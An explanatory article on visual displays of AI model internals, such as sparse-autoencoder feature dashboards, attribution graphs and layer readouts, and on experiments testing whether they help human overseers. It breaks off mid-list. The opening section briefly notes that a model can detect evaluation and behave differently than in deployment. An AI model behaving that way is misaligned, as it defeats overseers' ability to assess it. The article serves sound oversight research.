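# Which visual representations help people understand the internals of AI models

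## What can an overseer be shown of a model's insides?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can read their meaning directly. Researchers therefore turn parts of the computation into pictures, such as heat maps, synthetic images, pages of example texts and diagrams of connected parts. They make many of these pictures for overseers, meaning anyone who must judge what a model does or will do, such as an auditor, a safety researcher, an engineer or an ordinary user.

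Testing a model's outputs takes less work than looking inside it, and usually comes first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several limits of such testing. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model can also detect signs that it is being evaluated and behave differently than it does in use. A view of the internals might expose either problem, if the overseer can interpret it.

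### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. The cuts do not always fall where a reader would expect. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the unfinished phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Its tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate token, so the letters D, A and G were a single token, "dag". Image models start from pixels rather than tokens.

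The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, for instance from "Digital" to the end of the phrase, where the model needs a D. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

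h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those scores.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and its activation is one number or, for a channel in an image model, a grid of numbers. Anyone with full access to a model can record all its weights and activations exactly, but the record is an enormous quantity of unlabeled numbers.

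### From units to features

The natural first step is to see what a single unit responds to. Researchers did this by hand in older language networks and found some units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues describe a clean case, in which a neuron would be strongly active on the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output toward or away from blue things when someone changes its value. But many units respond strongly to several things that have no connection a person can see. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and a picture of what one responds to shows a mixture of those things.

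The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units. For example, a layer might have two units and three properties to represent. Three perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane, but the network can use three directions 120 degrees apart, with some interference between them. The first unit then has a value of 1 for the first property and −0.5 for each of the others, so its value changes whenever any of the three is present. A layer with thousands of units can fit a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can also arise in networks with enough units to represent each property separately.

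If properties lie along directions, those directions are a better thing to display than units. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. The commonest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that engineers train on the activations of the model under study. Its first half converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain, each multiplied by the direction d of its feature:

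h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. Neither term specifies what a feature means, so a person or another language model labels it afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing a description.

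Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation, while an SAE's features describe a state.

Both tools are trained systems that give approximate results and have their own faults. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and rare features vary the most. A set of features is therefore one workable way to break up the activations, and a display built from features shows an overseer a second model's approximation of them.

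### Observing a state and testing its effect

A feature that becomes active whenever a model gives a false answer may play no part in producing that answer, because activations can hold information that no later layer uses.

To find out, researchers intervene: they change an activation on purpose and see what else changes. One method is ablation, which removes the activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. Another is patching, which replaces it with the activation from a different run. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A researcher records an activation during the first run and inserts it at the same place during the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activation carried information about the country and the model used it. The size of the effect is

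effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of the output, here perhaps the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris".

A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since a second pathway may have carried the same information. A successful one shows that the activation influences the behavior, but not that researchers have found the whole mechanism. To test for that, they ask whether a set of parts is necessary (the behavior disappears when they remove it) and sufficient (the behavior survives when they disable everything else). Barez and colleagues note that a set of parts is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

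### The main displays

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an input image or text that is meant to show which parts the model's output depends on. It is brightest on the pixels or words calculated to have the most influence on the output. For image classifiers, the calculation often estimates how much the output score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

A feature visualization shows what would most activate a single unit. A program adjusts an image step by step until the unit responds strongly, producing a synthetic picture in which a viewer may recognize a texture, a curve or part of an animal.

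The feature dashboard serves a similar purpose for features in language models, mostly with real text. Each dashboard is a page that shows one feature's label, the texts that activate it most, its activation statistics and its effects on the output. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simplified version in a tool where a person pastes in a passage to learn whether a machine wrote it. The tool shows a verdict and a card for each of the most influential features, with the feature's label and its contribution to the verdict. It also highlights the tokens on which each feature was active.

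A circuit diagram shows the components that researchers credit with one behavior, and the links between them. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one component first copies each token's identity to the next position, and a second then uses those copies to find that C followed B the last time.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its edges are the estimated effects of one feature on another, calculated on a more readable stand-in for the model. In the graph for a prompt where the model completes an acronym, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that Ameisen and colleagues labeled "say DAG".

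A grid of layer-by-layer readouts is meant to reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the model's answer. It typically has a row for each layer and a column for each token, and each cell shows the word that a decoding method, such as the logit lens, extracts from the activations at that point. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public web tool, introduces the idea with the example of a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model answers correctly without writing "spider", and visitors can use the tool to look for that intermediate step.

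A gauge of internal traits shows how strongly a disposition, such as flattery, is present in a model at a given moment. A program measures how far the model's current activations extend along a direction that represents the trait, then draws the result as a bar or dial.

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Parts of the input credited with an output | What the network did with those parts | Engineers, domain experts, end users |
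| Feature visualization | A synthetic image that strongly activates a unit | The ordinary inputs that activate it | Researchers on image models |
| Feature dashboard | Texts, statistics, effects and a label for one feature | How the feature combines with others | Safety researchers, auditors |
| Circuit diagram | Components and links behind one behavior | Contributions from outside the drawing | Researchers |
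| Attribution graph | Features and their estimated effects on one prompt | Why attention moved information where it did | Researchers, technical auditors |
| Layer-by-layer readouts | Words decoded at each layer and position | Ideas that no single token expresses | Researchers, curious users |
| Gauge of internal traits | Strength of a chosen trait | Causes of the reading, and traits nobody chose | Engineers, end users |

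### Who the overseers are

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sorts audiences by what each can do with an explanation. Developers can change the training data or alter a behavior, so they need detailed analysis. Engineers who deploy a model want to know why it made a particular error. Clinicians need reasons in clinical terms so they can check them against medical knowledge. End users mostly have to decide whether to accept an answer, so they need a short rationale in everyday language. Auditors and policymakers need summaries of a whole system, so even a flawless attribution graph of a single prompt is of little use to them.

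People affected by a model's decision may never operate the model, but they want to know why the outcome occurred or what could change it, according to *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods. Overseers also differ in how much of a model they can access. Most methods need the model's weights and activations, so outsiders who study a closed commercial model depend on what its developer chooses to release.

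Some evidence suggests that current transparency practices serve technical people better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Of the builders, 53% said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the end users. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy, so the difference probably has more to do with what they get than what they want. However, the survey asked about features like source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, few of which come close to showing a model's internals. The results therefore don't show whether end users would be happier with a feature dashboard.

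### Faithfulness and usefulness

A display is faithful if it closely matches what the model computes. A faithful display can still be of no use to its reader, and Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness". Their example of an unhelpful finding is that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which could be correct and still leave a developer with no idea what to fix. Attribution graphs can also be hard to use because they are so large. Even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

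An explanation can also be clear but inaccurate, which is harder to notice. For example, an SAE may contain a feature that is active on words beginning with S and is labeled "starts with S". Yet the feature may not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. The label doesn't mention this exception, so an overseer who relies on it will wrongly predict that the feature is active on "short" and have no reason to doubt the prediction. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate that their outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether those outputs match the mechanism, which favors persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

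Running the model on a long list of S-words would show what is wrong with that label. But finding out whether the label helps people predict the feature's responses requires an experiment comparing people who have read it with people who haven't.

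## How can a test tell whether a picture helped?

To test a feature's label, such as "starts with S", researchers could show the label to one group of people and a few example words to another, then ask both groups which new words will activate the feature. The result would depend on what the researchers measure and what they compare the label with.

There are five ways to measure whether a display helps an overseer. From weakest to strongest evidence, they are people's ratings of the display, their predictions of what the model will do, their predictions of what a change will cause, their success in finding a known fault, and the quality of their decisions.

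### Ratings

The easiest test is to ask people whether they like a display, trust the model or feel that they understand it. Their answers indicate whether they would choose to use the display, which matters if using it is optional. But someone with a mistaken idea of a model can feel just as sure as someone with a correct one, so these answers can't show whether a person understands the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether higher ratings go with better understanding. Students rated each explanation on a seven-point scale for how well it showed why a model had made its prediction. They also predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the same input. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. This result is not evidence of a link, but it doesn't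 rule out a small one.

### Predicting what a model will do

Forward simulation is a test in which a person predicts a model's output, or a unit's response, on a new input. Unlike a rating, a prediction is right or wrong. Barez and colleagues express the benefit of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

benefit = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

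A badly designed test can make this difference misleading. Some explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for example, approximates a model around one input with a weighted sum of the input's features, and the version Hase and Bansal used also displays the model's output. People can also score well without knowing anything about the model if they solve the task themselves and assume the model gets it right. In their forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal therefore used inputs whose explanations people hadn't seen, with equal numbers that the model got right and wrong.

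Their 32 students first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again for the same new inputs. The students also took a counterfactual simulation test, in which they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

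Hase and Bansal tested five methods and collected 2,166 responses, but found only two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data, but by only 0.99 points on movie reviews. A method that showed the most similar stored example raised accuracy by 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on accuracy.

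Even the two improvements are tentative. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance if no explanation had any effect. The students also saw every item twice, so practice may account for part of the gain. A control group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong idea. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a heat map meant to mark the stretch that mattered. That stretch contained an added peak in one class and a valley in the other. Four groups saw heat maps that overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Their average accuracy on 20 test graphs was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively,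 where guessing would give 50%.

Afterwards, only 14 of the 51 people who had seen fully correct heat maps could name the right pattern, and some people who predicted well described a wrong one. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heat maps. People who use a real model rarely know whether a heat map is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense of understanding.

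In a harder test, people predict what will happen when something is changed. In counterfactual simulation, the change is to the input. To test a display of internals, the researcher could name a feature, say that its activation will be set to zero, and ask how the output will change. Someone who has only noticed that a feature tends to be active alongside false answers might do well at forward simulation, but would fail this test if the feature plays no part in those answers. A good score shows that a person knows what the tested parts do, but not whether they could find the part behind a problem without being told where to look.

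### Finding faults and making decisions

In a fault-finding test, researchers give people a model with a fault the researchers already know about, often because they put it there, and record who identifies it. This is close to what an auditor does, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Participants can also sometimes find the fault by questioning the model, without help from the display.

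Noticing that a model is wrong about a single case is a smaller version of the same task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions, which were the same with or without the formula.

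In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't. So the display that most improved forward simulation seems to have made people worse at correcting a serious error.

The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels. It didn't happen when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the final experiment the gap returned, but it nearly disappeared among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed the odd combination of rooms.

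The most direct test is whether people make better decisions with the display than without it. This accounts for everything that matters in practice, including whether people look at the display. But if their decisions don't improve, the test doesn't show whether the display was wrong, unread or unnecessary. The result also may not apply to other decisions or people.

Because such studies are expensive, researchers often replace the real decision with an easier proxy task, forward simulation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this substitute leads to the same conclusions. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI's explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it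 had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Photographs of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
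| Real task: correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference and trust both reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the version that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Their explanation is that a proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while someone with a real decision to make can skim them. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them think harder, 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. But forward simulation produced a tie, so the experiment shows that a proxy task can miss a difference between two displays, not that it can rank the worse display higher.

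### Confidence and accuracy

An overseer also needs to know how far to rely on their own judgment. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The simplest check is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy.

Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no judgments about a model without a picture, gets 60 right, and is 60% confident on average, so their overconfidence is zero. With a picture, they get 65 right, but their average confidence rises to 80%. They are now overconfident by 15 points, even though their accuracy has improved. This is false confidence, a rise in confidence or trust without a matching rise in accuracy.

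The harm depends on how people use the judgments. Suppose the person is equally confident about all 100 judgments in each condition, and a colleague checks any judgment made with less than 75% confidence. Without the picture, the colleague checks all 100 and has a chance to catch the 40 mistakes. With the picture, the colleague checks none, so all 35 mistakes go through.

Researchers can combine accuracy and calibration in one number, such as the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

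Without the picture: 0.60 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.40 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.24

With the picture: 0.65 × (1 − 0.80)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.80)² = 0.25

By this measure, the picture was slightly harmful, despite the five extra correct answers. If confidence had risen only to 65%, the score would have improved to about 0.23.

These calculations require confidence and accuracy to be on the same scale, which is not true of all experiments. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's own explanation of its reasoning on a related question. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. But accuracy was a percentage and people rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so we can't calculate how overconfident they were. Asking for confidence as a percentage would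 avoid this problem.

### What to compare the display with

An accuracy of 74% with a display means little unless we know how accurate people are without it. In the real task about meals, people with no AI were right 46% of the time, those who received recommendations without explanations 68%, and those who received both 74%. The explanations added 6 points, but comparing only the first and last groups would make it look as if they added 28.

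A test should also compare a complicated display with a simple one. If people predict a feature's responses as well from a plain list of example texts as from a full dashboard, the rest of the dashboard isn't helping them with that task.

The third comparison is with a display that looks genuine but whose content is meaningless for the case shown. This comparison is useful because any explanation, whatever its content, might make people read more carefully or feel more willing to follow the model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) created its control condition by shuffling real explanations so that each one appeared with the wrong case. Another option is to highlight parts of the input at random.

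*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) included random highlighting in a study where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyzed the data and estimated that heat maps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, pairs of similar reviews by 8, and heat maps of random words by 7. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain that the real heat maps were better than the random ones. Without the random condition, the whole 10 points would have looked like evidence that people had learned something from the words the model relied on.

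The effect of empty explanations varies between settings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier chess-puzzle experiment by the same researchers, in which people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after empty ones. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither meaningful nor random explanations raised people's self-reported trust. Researchers therefore can't use another study's estimate of the effect and need their own control condition.

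### How much could any explanation help?

When a display fails to improve decisions, the display may be poor, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the right answer. Let R(∅) be this decision-maker's expected score when it knows only how common each answer is, and R(X) its expected score when it also sees the full input X. Then

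largest possible gain = R(X) − R(∅).

The explanation doesn't appear in this formula. A program computes it from the input and the model's prediction, so it contains nothing that an ideal decision-maker couldn't already work out. Real people can't extract everything from the input, so an explanation can help by making the information easier to use.

People's unaided decisions already use some of that information. Let R(A) be the ideal decision-maker's score when it sees only those decisions. The room left for improvement is

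remaining room = R(X) − R(A).

An experiment then measures the actual effect, B(with) − B(without), where B is the average score that people achieve.

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 loan decisions, 30 of which are mistaken. An auditor who approved every decision would be right 70% of the time, and an ideal reader of the files would be right 90% of the time, so the largest possible gain is 20 points. If unaided auditors are right 80% of the time, and an ideal reader who saw only the auditors' decisions would do no better, a display could add at most 10 points. A display that raises auditors' accuracy to 83% gains 3 of those 10 points.

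In the hotel review study, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and nearly all of them contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Researchers could have predicted this disappointing result by running a pilot study without explanations and then doing the same calculation.

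When the question is about the model itself, the model's activations may contain evidence that the input and output don't. The upper limit would then have to be calculated for an ideal reader who sees the activations as well as the text.

Guo and colleagues tried their method on one such question, whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of three SAE features contained nearly all the useful information, and showing five raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. But the judge was another language model standing in for a person, so the effect on human auditors has not been measured.

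## When does a diagram make reasoning easier?

Redrawing a table of numbers as a curve adds no information, but it makes some reasoning easier for most people. They can see at once where a curve peaks, but to find the peak in a table they have to compare the rows. Cognitive scientists were trying to explain such differences long before anyone drew pictures of a language model's features. They worked with physics problems, weather maps and computer programs, so their results can suggest which displays of a model's internals will help, but they aren't evidence about those displays.

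### The same information with less work

The best-known account of when a diagram makes reasoning easier is *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987). Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference a reader can make quickly and easily from one is just as quick and easy to make from the other.

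Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, illustrates the distinction with a university that keeps its student files on paper. If the archivists shelve the files by student number, they can add each new file at the end of the last shelf, but they have to search the whole basement when a student forgets the number. If they shelve by name, they can find a file without the number, but they have to insert each new file among the old ones. Both systems contain the same information, and which one is better depends on what the archivists have to do most often.

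Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a representation into three parts: search (finding the relevant items), recognition (noticing that they fit a known rule), and inference (applying the rule). Related items may be far apart in a list of sentences. A diagram gives each item a location, and a good one places items that the reader needs at the same time next to each other.

One of their examples is a physics problem with two weights and three pulleys. The first weight hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A and down to the second weight. Pulley A itself hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C helps to hold up the second weight. If everything is in balance, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first? Larkin and Simon report that everyone they watched reached for pencil and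 paper. With the first weight set to 1, the solution is:

tension in the first rope = 1

tension in the second rope = 1 + 1 = 2, since the first rope pulls down on both sides of pulley A

upward pull of pulley C = 2 + 2 = 4

second weight = 1 + 4 = 5

The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the effort goes into finding the right facts for each step. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of short formal statements and counted how many a simple program would examine if it searched the list in order. The total was 138 over seven steps. The last step took 31, because the program had to find both ropes holding the second weight and then check that there wasn't a third. When they indexed the same statements by location, the program moved from each object to one connected to it, and never had more than two neighbors to choose from. These counts come from a simulation with a rigid search rule.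 A person would skip some statements and remember others, so the saving for people could be smaller.

In Larkin and Simon's geometry example, a diagram mainly makes recognition easier. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet at a point between them, and the task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are identical in shape and size. The proof relies on angles and segments that the verbal statement doesn't list. Starting from 15 statements, the program had to add 78 more, in 41 steps, to identify the points, segments, angles and triangles. The geometric reasoning then took five steps. Someone looking at a drawing sees the triangles with hardly any effort, and Larkin and Simon assume it takes none. Inference changes little because the proof applies the same rules in either format.

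Larkin and Simon claim these advantages only for some diagrams. The drawer has to put related items together, and many drawers don't. The reader also has to know how to use the diagram. Anyone can see which squares of a chessboard are empty, but a strong player also sees an open file, a line of empty squares leading toward the opponent's side. Similarly, force diagrams are largely useless to physics students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from them.

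Waszek thinks that this dependence on the reader limits what the theory can compare. In the pulley simulation, indexing by location only gives the program a quick way to get from an object to its neighbors, and a table listing each object's neighbors could do the same. A person might also use the drawing in ways the simulation never attempted, such as spotting a symmetry or finding the lowest weight. In the geometry example, the program identifies the triangles by a slow search, but Larkin and Simon don't count that work against the diagram because they assume the human eye does it quickly. The theory can therefore compare a drawing with a list only for a particular way of using each. It would treat the same diagram as two different representations when a novice and an expert look at it.

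Whether an attribution graph helps depends on who is reading it and what they want to find out.

### Offloading, re-representation and constraining

In *External Cognition* (1996), Scaife and Rogers approved of Larkin and Simon's attempt to spell out the steps of reading a diagram, but objected that it did not settle how much of the reasoning is done with the diagram and how much in the reader's head. They proposed three terms for how the diagram and the reader's thinking are related.

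Computational offloading is the extent to which one display reduces the mental effort of solving a problem, compared with another display that contains the same information. For example, a drawing of a pulley system shows which rope goes where, so the solver doesn't have to keep track of the ropes mentally.

Re-representation means putting the same structure into a different form, which can make a problem easier or harder. Multiplying LXVIII by X is the same task as multiplying 68 by 10, but it is much harder for people who grew up with decimal numbers.

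Graphical constraining happens when a diagram's layout rules out wrong conclusions. If a circle for dogs is inside a circle for mammals, and that circle is inside one for animals, then the dogs circle must also be inside the animals circle, so the reader can't easily conclude that dogs aren't animals.

An experiment by Bauer and Johnson-Laird, which Scaife and Rogers discuss, shows that the choice of diagram matters. People had to solve logic problems that required them to keep several possibilities in mind. The first diagrams, which represented the possibilities with abstract icons, didn't help. Later versions presented the same problems as an electrical circuit with switches, or as a jigsaw in which people completed a path by inserting pieces. People reasoned faster and more accurately with these than with sentences. Scaife and Rogers suspect that the circuit and the jigsaw turned the problem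 into a different and simpler one. Boxes and arrows with purely conventional meanings may likewise fail to help someone overseeing an AI model.

Scaife and Rogers also complained that designers assumed three dimensions were better than two, color better than black and white, animation better than still pictures, and interactive displays better than fixed ones, though few had worked out what people gained from any of these. They partly blamed this on what they called the resemblance fallacy, the assumption that a display produces a mental representation much like itself, so that a clear picture would be enough to produce a clear understanding.

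An experiment by Kaiser and colleagues suggests that an animation can help people recognize the right answer while they watch it without teaching them anything they can use afterwards. Many students who saw a still drawing of a ball leaving a C-shaped tube wrongly predicted that the ball would keep moving in a curve. When they watched animations of several possible paths, they nearly always chose the straight one. But students who saw the animations before the still drawing did no better on the drawing than students who had never seen the animations.

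Scaife and Rogers cite a suggestion by Koedinger and Anderson that reading information off a picture may seem easier than reasoning with symbols only because people have practiced it more. If so, an unfamiliar kind of picture would have no advantage over text.

### Conclusions nobody entered

When people put facts into a diagram, they can often read off further facts that they never put in. Shimojima, in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* (2002), calls this a free ride and demonstrates it with a table of printers, in which printer A has only functions F1 and F3, B has only F3 and F4, and C has only F1, F3 and F6.

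| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | | ● | | | |
| B | | | ● | ● | | |
| C | ● | | ● | | | ● |

The table shows at a glance that every printer has F3 and none has F2, although each cell records a fact about only one printer. Shimojima calls the meaning of a full or empty column "derivative" because it follows from the meanings of the individual cells.

The same arrangement makes some simple facts impossible to record. Suppose someone knows only that exactly two of the printers have F1. They can't enter this without choosing which two. They also have to fill in or leave blank every cell for the other functions, and a blank means that the printer lacks the function. Shimojima argues that this problem, called over-specificity, has the same origin as the free rides. Every possible table represents one complete state of affairs, so consequences are easy to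 read off, but partial information can't be recorded.

Both effects should occur with displays of a model's internals. In a grid of layer-by-layer readouts, a reader may notice that "spider" appears in the middle layers and is gone by the end, even though the program that made the grid decoded each cell separately. But the grid shows a word in every cell, including cells where the activations don't correspond to any single word. A reader who knows nothing about the decoding method will have trouble telling those cells from the rest.

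Readers also draw conclusions from details of a diagram that its maker chose for no particular reason. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume speakers are trying to be informative, relevant and orderly. If someone says that the Lone Ranger rode into the sunset and jumped on his horse, we assume he rode first, though "and" doesn't strictly mean "and then".

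Marks and Reiter applied this theory to a program that draws network diagrams automatically. One of their examples is a diagram of a computer's disk system in which every connection is correct but the layout is careless. One queue has a different line width from the rest, so it looks special. The disks fall into two clusters, which suggests two kinds of disk. Uneven spacing and a change of font create similar false impressions. Marks and Reiter wanted their program to detect and avoid such accidents.

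An overseer could make the same mistake in many places on an attribution graph. The graph's links are calculated, but a layout program or a researcher decides where each node goes. If a gap happens to separate two groups of features, the overseer may conclude that the model has two separate mechanisms. This argument rests on an analogy with language, though, and it would take an experiment to find out how often this happens.

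### What experts see

Cheng, Lowe and Scaife (1999) conclude in *Cognitive Science Approaches To Understanding Diagrammatic Representations* that good design can do only so much for a reader who doesn't know the subject. They describe a study by Lowe in which meteorologists and beginners sorted the markings on a weather map of Australia. Beginners usually separated two sets of roughly concentric curves, one in the southwest corner and one in the southeast, because they were far apart on the page. The meteorologists grouped them together because they knew, though no marking showed it, that both belonged to a larger weather system that continued beyond the edge of the map.

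Experts may also get information from a diagram's layout. Petre and Green interviewed five electronics engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, about the circuit drawings they worked with. Lines in these drawings show which components are electrically connected, so the drawer can use position for something else, such as placing components that work together near each other. Researchers call such informal cues secondary notation. According to Petre (2005), in *Relating cognitive dimensions to expert software development*, the idea developed during the analysis of an experiment on LabVIEW, a programming language in which people connect boxes with wires instead of writing lines of code.

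Green and Petre reported that experiment in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992), which criticized enthusiasts for treating visual programs as inherently better. People answered questions about what short programs would do, some written as text and others drawn in LabVIEW. They took twice as long with the drawings, according to *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, a research review by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues. In related observations, the electronics experts used spatial groupings, while the LabVIEW programmers seemed unaware of them and sometimes changed strategy halfway through a task. Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) concludes that the difference depends less on whether a notation uses text or pictures than on how well it supports the conventions that experts expect.

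The direction of the question matters too. Some questions run forward, from conditions to the resulting action, and others run backward, from an action to the conditions that would produce it. With textual programs, people answer faster when the notation is organized in the same direction as the question. The effect was weaker with the visual language LabVIEW, and a follow-up with Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a process moves between states, found no such effect. Two of the three Petri-net notations were worse than the matching text, and the third was about the same.

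Overseers reason forward when they ask what a model will do with a prompt, and backward when they ask why it refused one. A display that makes one kind of question easy to answer may help little with the other.

Other results in the review by Blackwell and colleagues are mixed:

- Scanlan found that programming students understood complicated conditions faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from structured text.
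- Curtis and colleagues tested nine formats for program documentation on professional programmers. Branching layouts helped in some tasks that depended on the order of execution, but concise, structured text in ordinary sequence did as well or better in most tasks.
- Pandey and Burnett gave people problems about matrices. With a diagram-based language, 73% of the solutions were completely correct, compared with 53% and 40% for two textual languages. The languages differed in many other ways, however, so the drawings may not have been the cause.
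- Stasko and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between students who learned an algorithm from text and students who also saw it animated.

The most enthusiastic report comes from industry, where two teams spent three months building the same system, one in the graphical language LabVIEW and one in the textual language C. The LabVIEW team got much further. Baroth and Hartsough, who reported the case, credit better communication with the customers, who were scientists and engineers already comfortable with circuit diagrams. With only two teams, we can't rule out that the LabVIEW team was simply better. But the explanation fits the laboratory finding that a diagram helps people who already know how to read that kind of diagram.

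### Tracing a path through a circuit

Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs are networks, so their usefulness depends partly on how well people can follow links. Imagine a small circuit that completes the prompt "The capital of France is". Someone could describe it in six sentences:

1. The Paris feature raises the score of the output "Paris".
2. The capital-cities feature activates the Paris feature.
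3. The word "France" activates the France feature.
4. The word "capital" activates the capital-cities feature.
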